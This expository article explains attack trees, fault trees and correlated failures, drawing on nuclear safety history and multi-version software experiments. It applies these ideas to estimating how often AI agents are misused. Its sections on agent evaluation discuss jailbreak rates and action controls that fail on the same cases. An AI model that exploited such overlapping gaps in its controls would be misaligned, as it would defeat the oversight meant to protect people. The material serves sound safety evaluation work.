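# Attack Trees and Fault Trees in Evaluating the Misuse of AI Agents

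## How attack trees and fault trees work, and what an agent evaluation measures

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could reach a harmful goal. The goal is at the top, and below it are the steps that lead to it, some of which are alternatives and some of which are all required. A fault tree has much the same shape, but it starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of cooling in a reactor, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers and security analysts use these diagrams for events too rare or too dangerous to observe directly. They split the event into parts, assign each part a probability or a cost, and combine the numbers from the bottom of the tree to the top.

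In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied this kind of reasoning to the misuse of AI agents. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. For misuse to succeed, a person has to get the agent to cooperate, the agent has to be good enough at the task to matter, and any safeguard that checks its actions has to let the harmful ones through. Researchers mostly test these conditions separately, so someone then has to decide how to combine the results. Multiplying them is often wrong, for reasons that reliability engineers worked out decades ago.

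### Fault trees and event trees

H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed the fault tree for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) dates the technique to about 1961, while Boeing, which later applied it to the Minuteman system, gives 1962. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), reports that the analysts drew only three trees for the missile, for three undesired events that included an inadvertent launch and an accidental ignition of the motor.

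Each tree has one unwanted event at the top, and gates connect each event to the ones beneath it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events feeding the gate occur, while an OR gate needs at least one. In the handbook's simplest example, device D fails if part A fails and either part B or part C fails, so the tree has one gate of each kind. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that such a tree covers only one top event and the causes that the analyst considers realistic. Each event must also either happen or not happen, so a valve that opens halfway is awkward to represent.

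An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It begins with a starting event, such as a fire, and splits at each system that could respond, once for success and once for failure, until every path ends in an outcome. The probability at each split is conditional on everything earlier in the path. For example, the analyst needs the chance that the second system works given that there is a fire and the first system has failed, which may be very different from its chance of working on an ordinary day. Where data for a split are missing, analysts usually build a fault tree to estimate the probability. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined event trees and fault trees in this way for nuclear power plants.

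### Attack trees and the price of opening a safe

An attack tree replaces the failing parts of a fault tree with an attacker who has a goal. The security specialist Bruce Schneier named the method, and his standard example is an attack on a safe. *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998), a US patent filed in December 1996, gives the full example, with a cost and a chance of success for every basic step. The figures are invented for illustration.

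| Step | Gate | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | OR | $10,000 | |
| 1. Learn the combination | OR | $20,000 | |
| 1.1 Find it written down | | $75,000 | 30% |
| 1.2 Get it from someone who knows | OR | $20,000 | |
| 1.2.1 Bribe them | | $60,000 | 25% |
| 1.2.2 Blackmail them | | $100,000 | 15% |
| 1.2.3 Threaten them | | $20,000 | 15% |
| 1.2.4 Eavesdrop | AND | $60,000 | |
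| 1.2.4.1 Listen to a conversation | | $20,000 | 60% |
| 1.2.4.2 Get someone to state the combination | | $40,000 | 20% |
| 2. Pick the lock | | $30,000 | 70% |
| 3. Cut the safe open | | $10,000 | 80% |
| 4. Get the installer to fit it badly | | $100,000 | 15% |

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Eavesdropping requires both of its steps, so an AND node adds their costs of $20,000 and $40,000 to get $60,000. There are four ways to get the combination out of a person, and an OR node takes the cheapest, which is threats at $20,000. That is less than the $75,000 for finding the combination written down, so learning the combination costs $20,000. At the top, the attacker's options cost $20,000, $30,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and the attacker chooses the cheapest, which is cutting the safe open for $10,000.

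In *Attack Trees*, the magazine article that popularised the method, Schneier (1999) swaps two of these prices, so that a bribe costs $20,000 and threats cost $60,000. He considers an attacker with no special equipment, which rules out cutting and makes bribery the cheapest attack. If the owner pays the employee more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the attacker turns to threats instead. Bribery now costs $60,000 more, but the cheapest attack costs only $40,000 more.

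The main difference from a fault tree is that an attacker can look for an easier route when a defender blocks one. In the patent, Schneier describes safety and reliability as security "with entropy as the attacker" and holds that the same analysis serves both. This is true of the gates but less true of the numbers, because a worn valve does not switch to another way of failing when an engineer reinforces it against the first.

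A tree can also be incomplete. Omitting an alternative under an OR node makes the target look safer than it is, while omitting a requirement under an AND node makes the attack look easier than it is. Schneier handles missing alternatives by adding an "unknown attack" node under the OR nodes, with a value that depends on how long the analyst has spent searching. An analyst who has hardly looked should assume that an unknown attack is cheap. This acknowledges that the tree may have gaps, but it makes the result depend partly on the analyst's judgment of their own search.

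Schneier defined the meaning of a tree only informally. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines an attack as a collection of basic steps, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it permits. In the paper's example of breaking into a building, each attack combines opening the door with one other step: stealing a key, forcing the lock, or picking the lock. Two trees with different shapes mean the same thing if they permit the same set of attacks. The definition ignores the order of the steps, which an event tree keeps.

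With that definition, they could determine when a value can validly be calculated from the bottom up, as in the table. The rule for AND has to distribute over the rule for OR, as multiplication distributes over addition. The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition, because x + min(y, z) always equals min(x + y, x + z), but the cost of defending against every attack does not. Suppose that guarding the building's door costs $5,000 and protecting against each of the other steps costs $10,000. One guard stops all three attacks, so $5,000 is enough. Adding up the cheapest defence for each attack gives $15,000, because it counts the same guard three times. Probabilities have the same problem whenever a step or a cause appears in more than one place.

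### Putting probabilities on the gates

For an AND gate with two inputs the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. With more inputs the chain continues, each factor conditional on all the earlier ones. This holds always. Under the independence assumption, that one event does not change the probability of the other, P(B | A) is simply P(B), and the separate probabilities can go straight into the product.

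When an attack needs two steps to succeed, their separate probabilities do not determine how often it works. Schneier's eavesdropper hears the conversation with probability 0.6 and gets someone to state the combination with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the attack works 12 percent of the time. It works 20 percent of the time if people state the combination only where the attacker is listening, and never if they state it only where the attacker cannot hear.

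Steps can also be dependent because the people attempting them differ in skill. For example, suppose an attack has five steps and is attempted by two equally large groups, experts who succeed at each step 90 percent of the time and novices who succeed 10 percent of the time. The overall success rate for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the five rates gives about 3 percent. But about 30 percent of people would complete all five steps, nearly all of them experts. The steps are independent within each group but dependent when the groups are pooled, because someone who passes the first step is probably an expert and will probably pass the second.

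For an OR gate the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction corrects for the cases in which both occur, which the sum counts twice. If the inputs are independent, it is easier to work out the chance that none occurs and subtract that from 1: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The patent wrongly gives plain addition as the rule for independent inputs. Addition is exact only for events that cannot occur together. For the safe, adding the chances of picking the lock (70 percent) and cutting the safe open (80 percent) gives an impossible 150 percent. For rare failures the overlap is tiny, so engineers add the probabilities with little error.

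With the correct rule, and assuming independence, the probability at the top of the safe tree is about 98 percent for an attacker who tries everything. An attacker who makes a single attempt by the most promising route succeeds 80 percent of the time. Schneier also lists how often a hypothetical attacker would choose each branch, with the shares at each OR node adding up to 100 percent. An attacker who follows those shares and makes one attempt succeeds about 53 percent of the time. A single probability at the top therefore doesn't mean much unless the analyst states what kind of attacker it describes.

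### Minimal cut sets and causes that appear twice

A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of those failures would leave a combination that is not enough. In the handbook's example, where D fails if A fails together with B or C, the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Seven of the safe's eight minimal cut sets are single steps, and the eighth is the pair of steps that make up eavesdropping. A minimal cut set with only one member deserves attention first, because that failure alone can cause the top event.

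Analysts usually estimate the probability of a fault tree's top event by adding up the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. If A, B and C each fail independently with probability 0.1, the cut sets {A, B} and {A, C} each have probability 0.01, and the sum is 0.02. The exact probability is 0.019. The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the case where all three parts fail.

The error is much larger when the repeated cause sits beneath an AND gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of identical valves, installed so that one can do the job if another fails. A single manufacturing defect, or a shared sensitivity to the environment, can disable all the valves at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two valves has a 5 percent chance of failing through its own wear, and there is a 5 percent chance of a batch defect that disables both. Tested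 alone, each valve fails 9.75 percent of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives just under 1 percent for the chance that both fail. But the minimal cut sets are {defect} and {wear in the first valve, wear in the second}, and the defect alone contributes 5 percent. The true figure is 5.2 percent, more than five times the product.

No amount of testing each valve by itself would reveal this, because each one really does fail 9.75 percent of the time. Someone has to find the shared cause and add it to the tree as a separate event, or test the valves together and count how often both fail.

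### Two layers that miss the same cases

Often nobody knows the shared cause, and all that is available is a record of which cases each layer of protection caught. The correlation of misses, written φ (phi), then describes the overlap. It is 0 when two layers miss independently. If the first layer misses a share p₁ of harmful cases and the second a share p₂, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

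The first term is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both layers miss, if the layers fail independently. The second is the excess due to overlap. If two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful cases and φ is 0, the joint miss rate is 1 percent. If φ is 0.4, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent. The second layer then misses 46 percent of the harmful cases that got past the first, although it misses only 10 percent of harmful cases overall. For the two valves, φ is about 0.49.

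A low φ can mislead when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose the first layer misses 10 percent of cases and the second misses 1 percent, and the first also misses every case the second misses. The first layer then adds nothing to the second, but φ is only about 0.3, because it can reach 1 only if both layers miss equally often. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs do not determine the joint miss rate, so measuring it requires recording the results of all the layers on the same cases.

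### What an evaluation of an agent measures

Evaluations of misuse supply numbers for nodes in trees of this kind, and most of them measure one of three things.

Tests of safeguards measure how often someone can get harmful help from a model built to refuse it. A safeguard may be training that makes the model decline such requests, or a classifier, which is a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help despite the safeguards. The result is usually the share of harmful requests that succeed, which depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If one attempt in a hundred works and attempts are independent, a person who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent. Some requests may be much harder to get through than others, which lowers that chance, and a persistent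 attacker learns from each refusal, which raises it.

Capability uplift is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of causing harm, or the scale of that harm. Measuring it requires a comparison with what a similar person could do without the model, using a search engine and other available tools. An impressive answer gives no uplift to someone who could have found it in a library. It also matters how the increase is expressed, because going from 1 to 3 percent and going from 50 to 52 percent are both gains of two percentage points, but the first triples the number of successes. Researchers often remove the safeguards before testing to see the model's full ability, so their results describe a person who has already bypassed those safeguards.

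An action control is a check outside the model that allows or blocks an action the agent proposes, such as sending money or deleting files, or escalates it to a human or another system for a decision. The result that matters for misuse is the share of harmful actions the control lets through. That figure means little without the share of harmless actions the control stops, because a control that blocked every action would let no harmful ones through but would make the agent useless.

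None of these is a measure of harm. A jailbreak may extract a wrong or useless answer. A large uplift does no damage if the safeguards hold or if nobody with a motive tries to attack. An action control with a poor record may receive no harmful proposals because the model refuses to make them. Even an excellent control cannot stop someone who reads the agent's advice and acts on it elsewhere, because no proposed action reaches the control. Each measurement also leaves out the consequences, which depend on the victim's defences and on what happens after the attack.

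Combining the numbers in a tree requires each one to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If an agent is to carry out the harmful task itself, the tree requires its ability on the task after a successful jailbreak, which may make the model less capable. The tree also requires the control's miss rate on actions that a jailbroken agent proposes, which may differ from the actions used to test the control. Numbers taken from elsewhere, such as the benchmark scores used in nine cyberattack models, also may not hold at that point in the chain.

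Multiplying the rates as if they were independent can produce a large error. Suppose that safeguards fail on 20 percent of harmful tasks, that the agent is capable of 30 percent of them, and that the controls would let 10 percent through. Multiplication gives 0.6 percent as the share of tasks that meet all three conditions. Even if all three rates were measured on the same tasks, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, depending on how much the three sets of tasks overlap.

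An end-to-end test runs the whole chain, from the first request to the final outcome, and avoids the problem by counting completed misuses directly. But completed misuses may be rare. At a true rate of 0.6 percent, 500 full runs would produce about three, and 300 runs without any would still be compatible with a rate of 1 percent. For the most serious harms, nobody can run the last step, so researchers have to go back to estimating the rate of completed misuse from parts of the chain.

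## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and failures with a common cause

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor's core was to melt, which had not yet happened in any water-cooled commercial reactor. A study it had sponsored in 1957 estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. For the probability, the Commission relied on a poll of experts, whose answers were around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

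Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed an attempt to calculate the probability from the parts of the reactor. The work took three years and about 70 person-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the project in January 1975 and published the final report that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

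### Joining event trees to fault trees

Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, one with a pressurised-water reactor and one with a boiling-water reactor, the two types in wide commercial use in the United States. In both types, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, and the fuel melts if nothing removes that heat. The team looked for the significant ways this could happen. Some started with a loss of coolant, as when a pipe breaks, and others with a disturbance that forces the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of grid power.

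Each of these events started an event tree. The team had few records of whole emergency cooling systems failing, but better records of failures in pumps, valves and pipes, and of mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. So they used fault trees to calculate how likely each system was to fail, and entered these probabilities at the branches of the event trees.

If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the fault tree shows a 1 percent chance that the emergency cooling system then fails, this path leads to one core melt in a million reactor-years. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in a core melt gives the total frequency of core melts.

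The total chance of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the team expected the country to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team estimated that most core melts would kill nobody, and that the chance of an accident at any of the 100 plants killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year. In the executive summary, they compared this with the chance of a meteor killing as many.

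The *Reactor Safety Study* gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction. The NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains that each failure rate had a range instead of a single value, and that the team considered results accurate to about a factor of ten good enough for estimating risk.

### Safety systems that fail together

An event tree can represent a dependence the analyst knows about. For example, if a power failure would stop both the emergency pumps and the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the air inside the building, the tree can branch on electric power first. Both systems then fail with certainty on the branch without power.

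Shared causes that nobody has identified or measured are harder to include. Rubel (1976), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw little evidence that anyone was seriously applying formal methods to what engineers then called common-mode failures in reactors. Rasmussen's team did try. For some groups of components, they calculated one probability assuming that the components failed independently and another assuming a strong link between them, then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product).

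One notorious result concerned control rods, which go into the core to stop the chain reaction. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. A single rod failed with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail with a probability of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one failure in every hundred involved all three rods, the figure would be one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team's answer was

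√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion.

In 1977, after congressional hearings on the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including critics and defenders of the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The figure that assumed independent failures was absurdly low, and they saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher than the logarithmic midpoint.

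The geometric mean also falls with every extra rod, even if the evidence about shared causes stays the same. With five rods, the estimate that assumes independent failures would be 10⁻²⁰, and the geometric mean would drop to 10⁻¹³.

The reviewers preferred an estimate based on experience. In 659 reactor-years of operation, one shutdown system, at a reactor in Germany, had been found inoperable during a test. From this, Lewis and colleagues calculated that such a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times a plant needed it, four to five times the study's estimate. A rate based on a single failure is very uncertain, but it includes the effect of any shared causes.

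### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was revising its draft, a fire disabled much of the safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It started in a room where the cables for two reactors came together, directly below their control room. Workers were using a candle to look for air leaks when the flame set fire to foam insulation, according to a campaign group's account, *40th Anniversary of Browns Ferry fire signals US reactors still vulnerable* (Beyond Nuclear, 2015).

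The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that the fire started at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, the operator noticed controls and instruments behaving strangely. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered its cooling systems.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that circuits for both sets of the plant's duplicate safety equipment failed. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) adds that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and most of those for the other. Safety rules required the plant to keep the cables of duplicate systems apart so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both, but Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had violated these rules. A fault tree based on the design documents would therefore have assumed a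 separation that did not exist.

The operators lowered the pressure in the first reactor so that a pump meant for another purpose could supply it with water. They needed relief valves to keep the pressure down, but seven of the 11 failed early in the fire. The other four failed after five and a half hours, which left only a pump that was too small to supply the reactor for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the reactor shut down safely.

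In the final version of the study, Rasmussen's team estimated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. The last four valves relied on the same tank of compressed air and failed when it ran out. The team instead assumed that failure was equally likely at any moment, with an average wait of five and a half hours, which gave a 63 percent chance of the valves failing earlier than they did. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that had travelled 250 miles on one full tank a 15 percent chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

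### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Lewis and colleagues considered event trees and fault trees, with adequate data, the best available way to estimate accident probabilities, and they urged the NRC to use them more. But they thought that a factor of five greatly understated the uncertainty in the results, although they could not say by how much. They also could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The main calculation gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, which biased the estimate upward. The treatment of common causes may have biased it downward.

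Besides using the square-root calculation, Rasmussen's team considered common causes only in accident paths that they had already selected as likely enough to matter. An analyst who selects paths this way may discard one because it needs three unlikely failures, even though a single fire or earthquake could cause all three. The reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and human error added little risk as starting events. They advised the NRC to concentrate on preventing or withstanding eight kinds of starting events, including fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, and floods and tsunamis.

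They disagreed among themselves about accidents that nobody had thought of. Some believed that these would multiply the total by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed hardly any that the study had missed. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was not very reassuring, because the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 100 per year. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and most of the difference depended on its trees.

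In January 1979 the NRC accepted many of the criticisms and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Lewis and colleagues had singled out the summary because it was the most widely read part of the study, yet it did not adequately convey the uncertainty of the probabilities or the full consequences of an accident.

### Three Mile Island and the case for the trees

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human error were important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings.

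The accident greatly improved the method's standing. An NRC guide from the following years describes risk assessments for the Indian Point, Limerick and Zion plants and notes that a growing number of others were under way. By the 1990s every US nuclear plant had submitted a risk assessment, and the NRC now gives these assessments a major role in regulation.

At the study's total rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of any core melt in 500 reactor-years is only about 2.5 percent, so Three Mile Island did not confirm that total, although one accident is too few to establish a different rate. Industry reviewers argued that the original estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc., judged in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small.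 In 1982 the same company concluded that the study's probabilities were too low, and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the company's new figures were about 30 times too high.

Defenders of the method can point to the weaknesses that the trees revealed in particular plants. In the pressurised-water reactor, the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. By the time of the Lewis review, operators of plants with the same problem had dealt with it. They could see that it was worth fixing without knowing whether the total chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

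A history published by the NRC similarly says that fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but that their odds of a meltdown were realistic only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to identify the important accident sequences. Finding weaknesses also requires that imagination. Rasmussen's team did not rank fire among the important causes of accidents, so their ranking would not have led anyone to inspect the cables at Browns Ferry.

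### The beta factor

Engineers needed a way to put shared causes into a tree using evidence from real failures. Karl Fleming, of the reactor company General Atomic, proposed a simple one in the mid-1970s. The beta factor, written β, is the share of a component's failures that also takes out its twin. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers both pumps failing at the same time from separate causes. If Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001, so the joint probability is about 0.0001. Assuming independence would give 0.000001, about 100 times lower.

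Nearly all of the joint probability comes from the shared causes, so preventing every separate failure would barely reduce it, while halving β would almost halve it. For failures this rare, β nearly equals the correlation φ, and both are about 0.1 here.

Analysts estimate β from records of past failures by counting how many involved one component and how many involved several. Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh describe a database for this purpose, which staff at Idaho National Laboratory compile for the NRC from nuclear plants' event and failure reports. Shared failures are rare at any one plant, so analysts usually pool records from many plants. The resulting β therefore depends partly on their judgment of whether a failure at one plant could happen at another with different equipment or maintenance.

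A single β is too crude for three or more components because it treats every shared cause as disabling the whole group, so a third pump appears to add almost no protection. The alpha factor model instead uses separate fractions for events that disable one component, two components, and so on. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, describe it as one of the most widely adopted models.

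For example, suppose that in groups of three pumps, one pump failed in 95 events, two failed in 3 events and all three failed in 2 events. That makes 107 pump failures, of which 12 had a shared cause, so β is about 0.11. But only 6 of the 107 occurred in events that disabled all three pumps. If each pump fails with probability 0.001, the chance of losing all three is about 0.000056, half of what the single β would give. O'Connor and Mosleh extend the model to account for the cause of each failure.

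According to a guide prepared for the NRC, these factors are meant for the shared causes that remain after the analyst has added the known ones to the tree as separate events. A fire in a particular cable room, for instance, should be its own event.

### The flooding at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The emergency generators started, but a tsunami then flooded generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. The plant's design allowed for up to eight hours on batteries while workers restored power. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, restoring power took nine days, and three reactor cores overheated in the meantime.

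Losing the grid and losing the generators are each unlikely, and multiplying their probabilities makes losing both look almost impossible. At Fukushima, a single earthquake led to both. A β based on routine generator failures would not have captured this risk either, because the recorded failures come from faulty parts and poor maintenance far more often than from a tsunami flooding a whole site.

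In 1975, Rasmussen's team judged the risk from tsunamis negligible because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves they expected. The wave at Fukushima was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. Extra generators in the same low-lying buildings would have flooded too.

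## Independently written software that failed on the same inputs

Two identical pumps can fail at different times because they wear differently, but an input that produces a wrong answer from one copy of a program produces the same wrong answer from another. In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming to protect against such shared failures. Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer.

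The benefit depends heavily on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and do so independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some proponents concluded that each version would need less testing, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Engineers could estimate a beta factor for pumps from records of past failures, but nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently.

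### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported such an experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

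The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they trusted. They recorded a failure if any of 241 outputs, most of them intermediate results, was wrong. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs.

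To test independence, they calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the chance that no version fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the versions' individual failure rates if the failures are independent. The formula gives about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

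This count understates the overlap, because an input on which eight versions fail counts only once. On average, a pair of versions failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. If their failures had been independent, the average would have been about 0.4. One version from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

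About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gives different answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification.

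### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, at UCLA, and his former students. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study, six teams wrote versions of a flight-control program. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that programs can fail together because of faults that are not identical, and that the UCLA team had not published a test of independence. They also noted that identical faults were much more common among those found after acceptance, when testing found only five faults, including one identical pair. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves common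 ones. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 versions from four universities, which also rejected independence. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part.

Critics also objected that three versions giving three different wrong answers would at least reveal a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That depends on the application. The A310's controller, for example, could disconnect when its two programs disagreed, because the aircraft could land safely without it. In any case, voting separately on each of the 241 outputs, as critics had suggested, gave the same results as before.

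The critics had a stronger argument about scale. The 1986 programs averaged 554 lines and were written by students. UCLA's programs were also small and written by students, so that study could not settle the question of scale. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested.

On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a majority of three on about 40, so they did not conclude that voting was useless. If the versions had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on about one. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average improvement is weak evidence about a particular system.

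### Why hard inputs make versions fail together

Programmers who work independently may still make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered a large population of programs that different programmers might write from one specification, and defined the difficulty θ(x) of each input x as the share of these programs that fail on it.

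If two programs are picked independently, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². At any given input, they are therefore independent. But the probability that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all the inputs, which is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the usual product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, even versions written without any contact will fail together more often than the product predicts.

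For example, suppose that 90 percent of inputs are easy and defeat 2 percent of programs, while the other 10 percent are hard and defeat 42 percent. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.06, and squaring it gives 0.0036. The true joint failure rate is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.42² = 0.018,

which is five times higher. The difference, 0.0144, is the variance of the difficulty. If the first program fails, there is a 70 percent chance that the input was a hard one, and this raises the second program's chance of failing from 6 percent to 30 percent. The correlation φ is about 0.26, although neither programmer influenced the other. This is the same effect as mixing experts and novices in an attack with several steps, except that here the inputs differ instead of the people.

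High failure rates do not by themselves make failures dependent. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. Because the two conditions are similar, both coins land tails 26 percent of the time, barely more than the 25 percent expected if they were independent. The gap can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In another of their examples, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under their model it takes 17. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

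A project manager cannot use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ would require many versions of the same program. But the formula does show that keeping teams apart cannot guarantee independent failures. Excess joint failures also do not prove that the teams shared an education or a textbook, because differences in difficulty between inputs can cause them on their own.

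### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

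The covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for method A are also hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the two-class example, suppose a second method also fails on 6 percent of inputs overall, but on 6.5 percent of the inputs that are easy for the first method and 1.5 percent of those that are hard for it. The joint failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.065 + 0.1 × 0.42 × 0.015 = 0.0018. This is half the rate expected under independence and a tenth of the rate for two programs written with the first method.

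In practice, someone has to find methods with opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the 1986 data and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They also warned that a much less reliable second method can reduce reliability by more than its diversity improves it. With majority voting among three versions, mixing methods can make the system less reliable even when all the methods are equally reliable on average.

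### The same specification given to coding agents

Coding agents make it easy to produce many versions of a program and to deliberately vary how they are produced. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 underlying models, and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

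| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that failed at least once | 21 | 21 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
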